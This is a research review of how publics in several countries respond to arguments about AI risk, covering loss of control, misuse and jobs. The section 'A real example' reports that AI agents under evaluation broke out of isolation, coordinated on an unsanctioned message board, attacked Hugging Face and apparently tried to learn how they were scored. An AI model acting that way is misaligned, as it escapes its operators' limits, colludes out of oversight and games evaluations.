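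Public awareness has also grown since then. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* found that the share of Americans who named AI, unprompted, among three likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026. The Prolific samples had only about 300 people, but the rise is too large to be noise. An article that worked in 2023 by introducing people to the idea would now reach many who already know it.

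Before-and-after studies can be even more misleading when the audience is self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 attendees who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70% after the talk. People who choose to attend a talk on that subject are a poor guide to opinion in Massachusetts, let alone in the Netherlands.

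### The British dial test

The dial test in *UK Compass* is the main British evidence on how people react to the loss-of-control argument. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for the study between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Stone (2026) states in the full version, *The UK AI Compass*, that philanthropy paid for the work and that no funder influenced its questions or findings.

Respondents heard five messages, and each asked for a different policy.

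| Message | What it asked for | Dial score after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Legal powers for Britain's AI Security Institute to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 |
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 |
| Long-term | Human control over AI, with safeguards built now | 53.9 |
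| Innovation and growth | A flexible, pro-innovation approach with clear rules based on risk | 62.5 |

The long-term message, which warned of runaway AI, started lowest and finished lowest, at 66.1 out of 100. By the end, though, it was not far behind the innovation message, at 68.7, and the workers message, at 68.8. All three finished well above the neutral score of 50.

The policies make these scores hard to interpret. In the regulator message, every segment of the public moved its dial up by 11 to 18 points in the twelve seconds when the speaker described the new powers. So people were rating the remedy as well as the danger, and the long-term message had one of the vaguest remedies. It might have scored much higher if it had proposed a regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems, which would suit a warning about losing control. The test also used only one recording per argument,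 so a dull sentence in the long-term recording would lower the whole argument's score.

After the recording ended, the average dial score for the long-term message briefly fell to 49.7. *UK Compass* interprets this as people starting to disagree. Yet it attributes the similar dip during the workers message to people disliking the prospect, not the message. If people use the dial this way, the fall after a warning about runaway AI could just as well mean that they disliked that prospect.

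When respondents later gave each message a considered rating, the long-term message, which warns about runaway AI, overtook the innovation message, which now came last. Alarmed Populists, a segment that is very worried about AI and hardly trusts the government to control it, gave the long-term message 77, close to the 79 they gave the regulator message and far above the 61 they gave the innovation message.

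*UK Compass* concludes that the argument is more persuasive when people have thought about it, but is a poor choice for political campaigns because it has little immediate effect. This advice is reasonable for a television debate but less obviously right for a newspaper article or a conversation with a neighbour, where people have time to think. Some of the argument's recovery in the considered rating probably comes from the change of method, because the workers message also scored higher there than at the end of the dial test.

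Five focus groups in April 2026 give some idea of why people resist the argument. In one group, a participant called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fears about computers failing in the year 2000. Another said that "you can just turn it off". A few people in one group don't represent Britain, but the objection about turning AI off is specific enough to answer. A message about runaway AI doesn't address it unless it explains why switching the AI off might be difficult.

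Britons say they worry about losing control of AI when asked directly in a survey. In Stone's figures, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI taking control of nuclear weapons, compared with 55% for AI replacing low-paying jobs. But they thought the nuclear scenario was much less likely. More frightening descriptions of it would probably not help much, since many people are already worried about it.

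### Last place in America

The loss-of-control argument did no better in the American MaxDiff test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each theme had three messages, so the result depends less on a single sentence than the British one does. Existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

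Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things they can't connect to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

The idea that people protect themselves from thoughts of death by dismissing the danger fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results, in which headlines about catastrophe made Americans rate the danger higher. People also seem willing to consider extinction when asked. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China, who considered preventing extinction, from any cause, a societal priority that deserved far more resources. The explanation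 about personal relevance holds up better, because someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still be more likely to sign a petition about their own job.

The paper combines this American ranking with Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries. The survey supports the claim that people in these countries worry about AI's effect on jobs (57%) and relationships (60%). It also identifies groups that worry about AI and tend to take political action, such as the "World Guardians", who follow the news closely and vote in large numbers.

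But Seismic did not test the 18 messages in that survey. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the World Guardians as particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms. This is a plausible inference from what the group worries about, but it is not based on how anyone responded to a message.

The survey also does not show that existential risk would come last in Germany or Poland. A message's MaxDiff score depends on how well the other messages do. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Europeans are more optimistic about AI at work and generally have stronger labour protections than Americans. If messages about jobs did worse in Germany for that reason, existential risk could rank higher there without persuading any more people.

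### A real example

An incident in July 2026 gave campaigners a new way to make the argument. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. AI systems had escaped their limits and worked together on something nobody had asked them to do, though the incident came nowhere near causing human extinction.

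Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of American focus groups in which the research firm tested messages about AI risk. The first was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, both with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. To support its warning about catastrophe, the July script cited similar warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

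In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering. They began bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* on their own.

The finding comes from focus groups, and Engagious gives no scores or group sizes. The August script differed in other ways too. It included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics. It also replaced an unconvincing claim that AI makes people dumber with the better-scoring claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the whole script more believable. To isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story, a message experiment would have to vary that story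 alone.

Still, the story addresses the weakness found in Britain, that runaway AI can seem frightening but far-fetched. A warning from another famous man does little to persuade someone who holds that view, but an example of AI agents getting out of a test environment gives them a reason to think it could happen.

However, the example may not have been necessary to win support for policies. In July, participants backed all six safety policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures, such as requiring a way to turn off AI in a crisis. Making people fear extinction may therefore add little to their support for such measures, although it could affect how much they care about the issue.

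### Weak or just unpopular

The loss-of-control argument came last in the American MaxDiff and had the lowest dial scores in the British test. These results may mean that the argument is weak in both countries. They could also mean that it raises concern fairly reliably, but loses when people compare it with arguments about things that affect them more directly.

For Americans, the second reading fits the evidence better. The catastrophe headlines raised perceived existential risk in both of Hoes and Gilardi's American experiments, so the argument has some effect. It would still rank last in a MaxDiff if every other argument were more appealing. But nobody has measured both relative appeal and the effect on perceived risk with the same messages, and a small rise in perceived risk doesn't mean the argument persuades as well as the alternatives. The jobs argument might change what people want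 the government to do more than the extinction argument does. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't report effects on policy views, so it can't settle this.

There is much less evidence for Britain. The long-term message recovered in the considered ratings, as the second reading would predict, and there is no obvious reason why headlines that affect Americans would not affect Britons. But the dial test had no control group, and Hoes and Gilardi pooled their British and American participants, so a British treatment effect similar to the American one is only a reasonable guess.

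The rankings in the two countries are also hard to compare because the tests set extinction against different topics. The American test used jobs, children, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, while the British one used a regulator, copyright, workers and innovation. Only the comparison between loss of control and work appears in both. Work did better both times, clearly in America and by 2.7 points at the end of the British dial test, where the workers message also included a complaint about global corporations sending profits overseas.

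All of these results except Engagious's also predate the Hugging Face break-in. Both last-place rankings date from the final months of 2025, when campaigners who wanted an example of AI escaping control had to rely mostly on laboratory tests and films. Repeating either ranking test now might produce a different result, but it might not if the break-in story worked mainly because it was news to people.

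Georgiadis's study, which had Dutch participants, is the only one of these message tests that included people outside the United States and Britain. France, Germany and Poland appear only in Seismic's survey, which measured opinions without testing a message, and Coleman and colleagues' study asked Chinese respondents about extinction in general. A message test in Germany would be especially useful because fear of extinction and optimism about AI are both common there, and no test has shown whether hearing the argument would change either.

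## Misuse arguments: weapons, surveillance and deepfakes

Unlike loss-of-control arguments, misuse arguments involve a human wrongdoer, such as a terrorist, a foreign government or the local police. People already understand why terrorists are dangerous, so misuse arguments are probably easier to believe. But the most plausible wrongdoer differs between countries. A warning about Russian drones would be more persuasive in Finland than in Brazil, and a warning about police cameras might even reassure people who trust their police.

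Misuse arguments are as hard to compare across countries as sovereignty arguments, because a wrongdoer who frightens people in one country may seem irrelevant to people in another. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't face this problem because they tested only Americans. Their participants ranked messages about weapons of mass destruction below those about jobs and children.

### The wrongdoers people think of

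*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) examines which stories about military AI people know in France, India, Japan and the United States. YouGov surveyed just over 500 people in each country in December 2022 and January 2023. Respondents read four storylines from English-language popular culture: AI gives humans better weapons, AI overthrows its creators, AI makes people question what it means to be human, and AI becomes a companion or guardian. The story about better weapons was the best known in all four countries, and respondents most often chose it as the one that had influenced their thinking.

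None of these storylines featured a human villain, but when asked what the stories had left out, many respondents mentioned one. Americans worried about the wrong people using AI, and some French respondents thought malicious use was almost inevitable, given how humans had used earlier technologies. Bode and colleagues conclude that *The Terminator* may influence people less than is widely assumed. Because respondents raised the human villain themselves, this is fairly good evidence that misuse occurs to people without a campaigner's help. Americans did not mention China or any other foreign state, so a misuse argument about China would add a culprit they had not thought of.

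Indian respondents were the most positive of the four publics, and some welcomed AI as a help to their army. More than a quarter of Indians named works of popular culture, mostly Indian films such as *Robot* and *Ra-One*. Japanese respondents were the least certain, with 43% answering "don't know" when asked about missing stories. Some also objected to war in general. Only 9% of Indians said that none of the four stories had influenced them, compared with 34% of Japanese.

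These contrasts are suggestive at best. Bode and colleagues interpreted the answers qualitatively and did not test the differences statistically. They also relied on people to know which stories had influenced them, which is hard to judge. In India, 15% of the answers to the last question were unusable, and some of those appeared to be AI-generated.

### Judging the uses themselves

In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 uses of AI. They recruited 1,421 people and analysed answers from 1,413. Each participant read about four randomly chosen systems and rated the risk each posed to 13 rights and values, such as safety, equal treatment and democracy, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk). Participants then said whether each system should be banned, regulated in some way or left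 alone.

Several systems on the list could support a misuse argument, such as those that alter a person's face in a political advertisement, store images of public transport users for facial recognition, or predict from people's personalities whether they will commit crimes. The EU's AI Act prohibits all three. On average, though, respondents rated all 48 systems as moderately risky and preferred regulation to a ban. Even for the prohibited systems, only about 18% of answers favoured a ban, compared with 9% for the least risky category, which included software that summarises books.

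Germans and Americans thought the systems were slightly less risky than the French and Spaniards did. Yet Americans were 11 percentage points more likely than Spaniards to want a system banned, and 6 points more likely than the French. Their 4-point lead over Germans could be due to chance. Lima and colleagues call the differences between countries small, but only about 13% of all answers favoured a ban, so an 11-point gap implies roughly 18% in the United States and 7% in Spain. Some of that gap may come from the samples, because the Americans were on average 12 years older than the Spaniards and about half as likely to have a background in computing.

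Germans were more divided. They were 8 points more likely than Spaniards to want a ban, but 5 to 9 points less likely than the other publics to want any regulation, which by the paper's definition includes a ban.

Lima and colleagues measured opinions of certain uses of AI but did not test how arguments change them. Respondents read a neutral one-line description of each system, with no examples of abuse. The results suggest, however, that making people more worried might not increase support for a ban by much. Each additional point of perceived risk to equal treatment went with only about 2 points more support for a ban, and the Americans wanted more bans than the Spaniards despite seeing less risk.

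The study can't show whether Germans and Americans differ on a particular use, such as facial recognition. Each person judged four of the 48 systems, so only about 30 people in each country judged any one of them. If a quarter of people want a ban, samples that small can reliably detect only gaps of about 31 points or more.

### Experiments on autonomous weapons

Most of the relevant experiments are about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. They show that Americans' views of these weapons are easy to change. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, describes a 2015 experiment in which 61% of Americans supported autonomous weapons that would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Only 41% supported them when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the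 alternatives. Because the two descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, it is unclear which mattered more.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment that separately tested some possible reasons for opposing autonomous weapons. The researchers randomly assigned 999 Americans to read one of five versions of a story about a UN-authorised military operation against insurgents. Participants chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Many more people preferred the autonomous drone when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling people that a commander would be responsible for civilian deaths made no clear difference.

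In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended this research beyond the United States with an experiment there and in Brazil, China and Germany. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

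Chinese participants had a different baseline but responded to the information much as the others did. This is rare evidence that an argument about a danger of AI can work in similar ways in very different countries. The center's summary gives neither sample sizes nor effect sizes, so it is unclear how similar the responses were. If each group had 500 people and the answer was yes or no, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point difference between countries in the information's effect.

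The terrorists and the aggressive state in this experiment were the weapon's targets, not its users, so the result about the enemy doesn't show whether a misuse argument works equally well whichever wrongdoer it names. To test this, researchers would have to vary who gets hold of the weapon. In addition, the information about risk was about mistakes, which can happen without anyone meaning harm.

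Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, also randomly varied descriptions of military operations. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, the study took place in Japan, and respondents were somewhat more willing to use autonomous weapons to defend their own country. This resembles the American result about protecting soldiers, but the two experiments used different scenarios, so comparing their effect sizes would tell us little.

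### When the wrongdoer is a foreign state

A campaign to restrict AI weapons could easily increase support for them if it warns people that a hostile country is building them. In a Gallup poll described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but respondents became more favourable when asked to suppose that another country was working on them.

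In a January 2026 Ipsos survey for *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were slightly more supportive of military AI. On a seven-point scale of support, someone with the least possible trust in Russia would score about 0.3 points higher than an otherwise similar person with the most.

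People who saw AI as risky for society were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own side to have it too, or that people who rate AI's risks highly may simply think AI is important. Confidence in international rules also went with support for military AI, again contrary to their expectations. Some respondents may give high marks to almost any statement, which would produce both results.

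Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, so two people from the same country typically differed far more than the averages of two countries did. Weapons that kill without human involvement had the least support in every country. Even so, average support for them fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89 out of 7.

This looks like a big change from earlier polls. In 2018, 61% of people across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports 62% opposition across 28 countries in December 2020, in a poll commissioned by a campaign against such weapons.

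The wars in Ukraine and Iran may have changed some minds since then, but the questions also differed. The earlier polls asked about weapons that select and attack targets on their own, while Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on the battlefield. The 2015 experiment suggests that a protective purpose can make such weapons much more acceptable, at least to Americans.

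### Deepfakes

Multi-country experiments on arguments about deepfakes or facial recognition are harder to find, if they exist at all. Deepfakes can also be misused by an unusually wide range of people and groups, from a classmate making fake nude images to a foreign government interfering in an election. An experiment with a single message about deepfakes would therefore test only one of several quite different arguments.

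In Britain, a message meant only to raise concern about deepfakes would probably have little effect because most people are already concerned. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports that 90% of respondents in a British survey were concerned about deepfakes. The researchers recruited the respondents through Prolific in late May and early June 2024, a few weeks before a general election, when political deepfakes may have been on people's minds.

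Arguments have more room to change what people want done about deepfakes. About one in four respondents in Lima and colleagues' study wanted to ban AI that alters someone's face in a political advertisement to influence voters. That was among the highest figures for any system in the study, but a large majority still did not want a ban. The study did not include Britain, so Britons who are concerned about deepfakes might be more likely to want one.

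### Police surveillance, with and without trust

Suppose a campaign group warns people that "the police can use AI to find your face in any crowd" and asks them to support a ban on live facial recognition. The group tests this message in one country where the public trusts the police and in another where it doesn't. People in the second country will probably find the warning more believable, but more of them will already want a ban.

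These differences in prior support and persuasiveness can cancel out. If 30% of people in a trusting country already want a ban and the message persuades one in ten of the rest, support rises by 7 points. If 70% of people in a distrustful country already want a ban and the message persuades two in ten of the rest, support rises by 6 points. The message is twice as likely to persuade an unconvinced person in the distrustful country, but its treatment effect there is slightly smaller.

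*Facial Recognition* (2020) reports a survey in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States that gives some idea of the public's initial views of the technology in each country.

| Country | Think their government has used surveillance negatively, % | Support government surveillance, % | Oppose it, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13 | 52 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 44 | 24 |
| Germany | 46 | 34 | 40 |
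| United States | 54 | 31 | 37 |

On these figures, more people in Germany and the United States would agree with the campaign group from the start. Britons were almost as likely as Germans to think that their government had used surveillance negatively, but were much more supportive of it. Persuading more Britons that the state has abused surveillance might therefore not turn them against surveillance. The survey asked about governments rather than the police, and some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise theirs.

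*Face Recognition* (2024) describes research in which people were more comfortable with the technology if they trusted whoever collected the images, and if they knew what the surveillance was for. A warning about face recognition should therefore be less persuasive to people with that trust, and mentioning criminals could make it backfire by reminding people why the police want the technology.

The same paper cites surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Monash University in Australia, in which people were open to police use if it had a clear public benefit and came with rules and privacy safeguards. Lima and colleagues also found that people in all four of their countries preferred regulation to a ban, so asking for strict rules would probably persuade more people who trust the police than asking for a ban would. Their study also gives little reason to expect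 a large difference in how dangerous people find police surveillance, because people in the four countries rated the risks of AI so similarly. However, it did not compare people who trust the police with people who don't.

The group could instead warn that "the software could mistake you for a wanted criminal". Someone who trusts the police can believe this without thinking worse of them. Rosendorf and colleagues' results suggest that a warning about mistakes would have similar effects in both countries, if people think about police cameras as they do about weapons. But this warning no longer involves a wrongdoer, so it is hardly a misuse argument.

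Bode and colleagues' findings suggest leaving the culprit vague, as in "the wrong people could use this to follow you". Americans and the French already think of such people without prompting, and readers who trust the police could imagine a stalker or a corrupt official instead. Naming criminals or a foreign state would be riskier, because it could increase support for the cameras the group wants to ban if worry about AI makes people want the police to have it. Jungherr and colleagues' results hint at this effect for armies.

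## Arguments about jobs

Warnings about jobs don't depend on a terrorist or foreign army, so they should persuade people in different countries more easily than warnings about misuse. Messages about jobs ranked near the top of Trippenbach and colleagues' American MaxDiff survey, and the workers message did well in the British dial test for *UK Compass*. But neither test had a control group, and a large message experiment in three countries provides better evidence.

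### A speech by an invented politician

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They randomly assigned people to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or none.

In the pessimistic speech, the politician promised to protect workers, warning that automation and AI would bring fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages while "tech tycoons" took most of the benefits. In the optimistic speech, the politician promised to promote these technologies, saying they would raise productivity and create jobs. In the balanced speech, the politician mentioned both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

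Respondents then answered yes or no to the question "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" and typed two arguments for or against. Later in the survey they could choose a petition to sign. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing. Every effect except the +0.8 is statistically significant.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses in their arguments | Willing to sign a petition |
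|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. An increase of 6.7 points is equivalent to persuading nearly one in five of the remaining 36%, which is a large effect for three paragraphs from an unknown politician. The politician's promise to act can't alone explain the increase, because the optimistic speech also promised action but lowered demand for intervention.

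Most people learned nothing new from the pessimistic speech either. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase the number. The speech made people more likely to mention job losses, but mainly those who had been optimistic beforehand, which is consistent with a ceiling effect.

None of the speeches made people think they were more likely to lose their own job, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were worrying about society rather than themselves. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found a similar pattern in a British experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age adults used generative AI. Those who used it didn't feel more at risk and came to see the technology more favorably, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left.

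### From concern to policy

The pessimistic speech was less useful for winning support for particular policies. Battiston and colleagues let respondents choose any number of nine policies, including a tax on robots, a minimum wage and breaking up big technology companies. All three speeches slightly raised support, by similar amounts, for redistribution, for education and training, and for constraints on big technology companies.

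Oddly, people who read a speech praising AI were more likely than the control group to want to constrain the companies that build it. A quiz may explain this. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and some gave up, especially if they were younger, poorer or less educated. The control group had no quiz and ended up with 3,304 people, while the other groups had between 2,650 and 2,773. People who passed the quiz may also be more likely to read a list of nine policies to the end and tick more of them.

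Battiston and colleagues reweighted their data by age, gender, education, income and employment, and the results became slightly stronger. Reweighting helps, but it can't correct for differences in patience. Comparing the speeches with one another is safer, because readers of all three had to take a quiz. Demand for intervention was 9.3 points higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, and the quiz can't easily account for that difference.

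When Battiston and colleagues kept only people who made fewer than three mistakes, the pessimistic speech's effect on demand for intervention rose to 8.9 points. They suggest that their main results may understate the effect a speech can have. This is weak support, because they excluded careless people from only one of the two groups they compared.

A more personal version of the argument may win more support for specific policies. Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment in which Anelli, Colantone and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution.

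The AI policies people support also depend on how they think AI affects the economy. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* finds that 37.5% of respondents expected broad economic harm, and that these people favoured taxing and regulating AI. They also favoured restricting immigration, which a union campaigning on AI may not want to encourage. Another 33.5% thought AI would complement workers' skills, and they preferred policies that help workers adapt. A warning about job losses probably won't persuade people in this second group to support a robot tax unless it first changes how they think AI affects the economy.

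The effects also seem to fade. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found that the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. With about 750 people per group, they would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's full effect, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. The American presidential election and the fall of the German government also happened between the two surveys.

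### The petitions

Researchers often ask people whether they would take political action, and people often say yes because saying so takes no effort. Battiston and colleagues made the question more realistic by putting three petitions on the petition website Change.org. One called for policies to promote technological change, one for policies to protect workers from it, and one for a balance of the two. Respondents saw the titles, could open screenshots of the full text, and chose one petition or none. At the end of the survey, they got a link to the petition they had chosen. Battiston and colleagues had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would worry about being identified.

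About 43% of respondents said they would sign, but only 320 people, or 3%, did. Of those, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match these signatures to the speeches people had read, so the table only shows how the speeches affected what people said they would do.

The optimistic speech made people less willing to sign petitions, mainly the pessimistic one. The balanced speech also reduced willingness to sign, mainly for the optimistic petition. The pessimistic speech had no clear effect on willingness to sign any of the three petitions.

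Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, and suggest that this helps explain why politicians say so little about it. The conclusion holds for two of their three speeches, but not for the warning about jobs. The estimated effect of that speech is +0.8 points, with a range from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. A campaigner who warns about jobs therefore has little reason to expect either fewer signatures or more. Politicians who praise AI or try to give both sides have the most to lose.

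The balanced speech made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign a petition. According to Battiston and colleagues, the fall in willingness to sign came mainly from people without clear prior views on AI. Hearing both sides may have convinced them that the matter was important but left them unsure which petition to support.

The pessimistic speech did make some people more willing to sign. Willingness rose by 6.7 points among respondents over 65 and by 5.1 points among those not in work, education or training. These groups largely overlap, because 24% of the sample were retired. Battiston and colleagues checked many subgroups, so one or two of these results could be chance. Still, retired people have no job to lose, so these results fit the idea that the argument works by making people worry about others.

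### How similar the three countries are

Battiston and colleagues say their findings are similar in the United States, Germany and Italy. The next table gives the effect of each speech on demand for intervention in each country, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Speech | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.3 (2.1) | +2.7 (2.3) | +10.8 (2.0) |
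| Balanced | +2.8 (2.1) | +0.3 (2.2) | +8.5 (2.0) |
| Optimistic | −5.7 (2.1) | −2.4 (2.2) | +0.4 (2.0) |

The pessimistic speech's effect was four times as large in Italy as in Germany, where it wasn't statistically significant.

With about 950 people per group in each country, the experiment could reliably detect differences between countries only if they were roughly 9 points or more, which is larger than the pooled effect of the pessimistic speech. So calling the effects "similar" can mean that the speech shifted opinion in the same direction in each country, but not necessarily by the same amount.

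One of the gaps between countries does seem to be real. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences by country, but the effect was 8.1 points higher in Italy than in Germany, with a standard error of about 3. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This alone isn't conclusive, because there are nine such comparisons (three speeches across three pairs of countries). But the pessimistic speech also made Italians 17.3 points more likely to mention job losses, compared with 7.0 points for Germans, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

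It is less clear that Italians are unusual. The estimated effects of all three speeches on support for intervention are higher in Italy than in the other countries, but this could be because the Italian control group happened to include few people who wanted intervention, which would make all the Italian estimates too high.

Comparing the pessimistic speech with the optimistic one avoids this problem because it leaves out the control group. The difference in demand for intervention is 12.0 points in the United States, 10.4 in Italy and 5.1 in Germany. On this measure Italians respond about as much as Americans, and Germans respond less. The gap between Americans and Germans, 6.9 points, is barely statistically significant. The American result is therefore probably a reasonable guide to Italy, but in Germany the same speech might have half the effect or less.

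Willingness to sign a petition also fell most clearly in the United States, by 5.1 points after both the optimistic and the balanced speech. It fell by 1.4 to 3.0 points in Germany and Italy, and none of those falls was significant. The differences between countries are small enough to be chance. Americans may also have been tired of politicians' speeches by then, since the survey ended the day before a presidential election.

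### Jobs and trust in democracy

Warnings about jobs might have political side effects. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) argues that seeing AI as a threat to jobs damages people's relationship with democracy. The paper first uses survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced jobs rather than created them were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, after controlling for other political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

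According to Tognetti (2026), in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*, the survey took place in April and May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Europeans weren't very alarmed. Their average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only slightly above the midpoint of 3, although ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, which reports the figure, calls it well above. People who are unhappy with their government may also expect the worst from everything else, which could explain the correlation between AI job fears and lower trust in democracy.

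Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. (An earlier version of the paper had a single American experiment with 400 people.) Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human work, and others read about one in which it creates new jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported more erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

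ScienceBlog describes the British effect as "very large", which usually means a difference of more than one standard deviation. The pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment changed demand for intervention by about a seventh of a standard deviation. It would be very surprising if a short scenario had a so much larger effect on people's real trust in democracy. More likely, many participants were judging how democracy would fare in the future they had just read about.

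Both groups in each experiment read a scenario, so the results also don't show how either group would compare with people who read nothing. The groups could differ only because the promise of new jobs made people more trusting, with the threat to jobs having no effect.

The two studies found opposite effects on political engagement. Granulo and colleagues found that people were less willing to engage after reading about lost jobs than after reading about new ones. Battiston and colleagues found that people were 3.8 points more willing to sign a petition after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, and the difference was 7.5 points in the United States. Americans took part in both studies, so a difference between countries can't explain the contradiction.

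The politician's promise may explain the difference. People who read only that AI will replace workers may conclude that politics is pointless, but a politician's promise to protect those workers gives them something to support. In the University of Vienna's account of the research, Granulo similarly suggests stressing that people can shape AI's effect on work through democratic choices. The outcomes also differ, because signing a petition takes a few seconds and engaging with future AI developments sounds like much more work. An experiment could test whether the promise matters by adding it to the warning for a random half of the participants.

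### Who gains when jobs disappear

Sacchi and Buzzelli asked when people would demand strict regulation of AI at work, and described several situations. In some, AI destroyed jobs, with or without extra profit for the firms that used it. In another, new jobs appeared alongside the losses.

Sacchi and Buzzelli's data come from Societal Challenges, Public Opinion and Public Policies (SCOaPP-11), a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey also asked about ageing, climate change and war. A technical report titled *Beyond the Kill Switch* accompanies it. Researchers presented early results in May 2024, when the survey covered ten countries, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Grand challenges and public opinion*. Sacchi and Buzzelli date the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one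 place and to 2024 and 2025 in another, perhaps because the eleventh country was added later.

Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared without any extra profit for firms, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the effects on jobs and profits mattered to people across the political spectrum. Voters for radical-right parties responded to them as strongly as anyone else.

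These respondents were most in favour of strict rules when jobs were lost and nobody gained. This is surprising, because campaigners usually assume that people are angriest when a company gets rich by firing its staff. Both the workers message in *UK Compass* and the pessimistic speech use some version of that idea. The respondents may have thought that a government could tax profits, or that profits might eventually lead to new jobs, and seen losing jobs for nothing as pure waste. If so, "your employer will replace you with something no better" might be a stronger message than "your employer will replace you and pocket the difference". None of these studies tested the two messages against each other.

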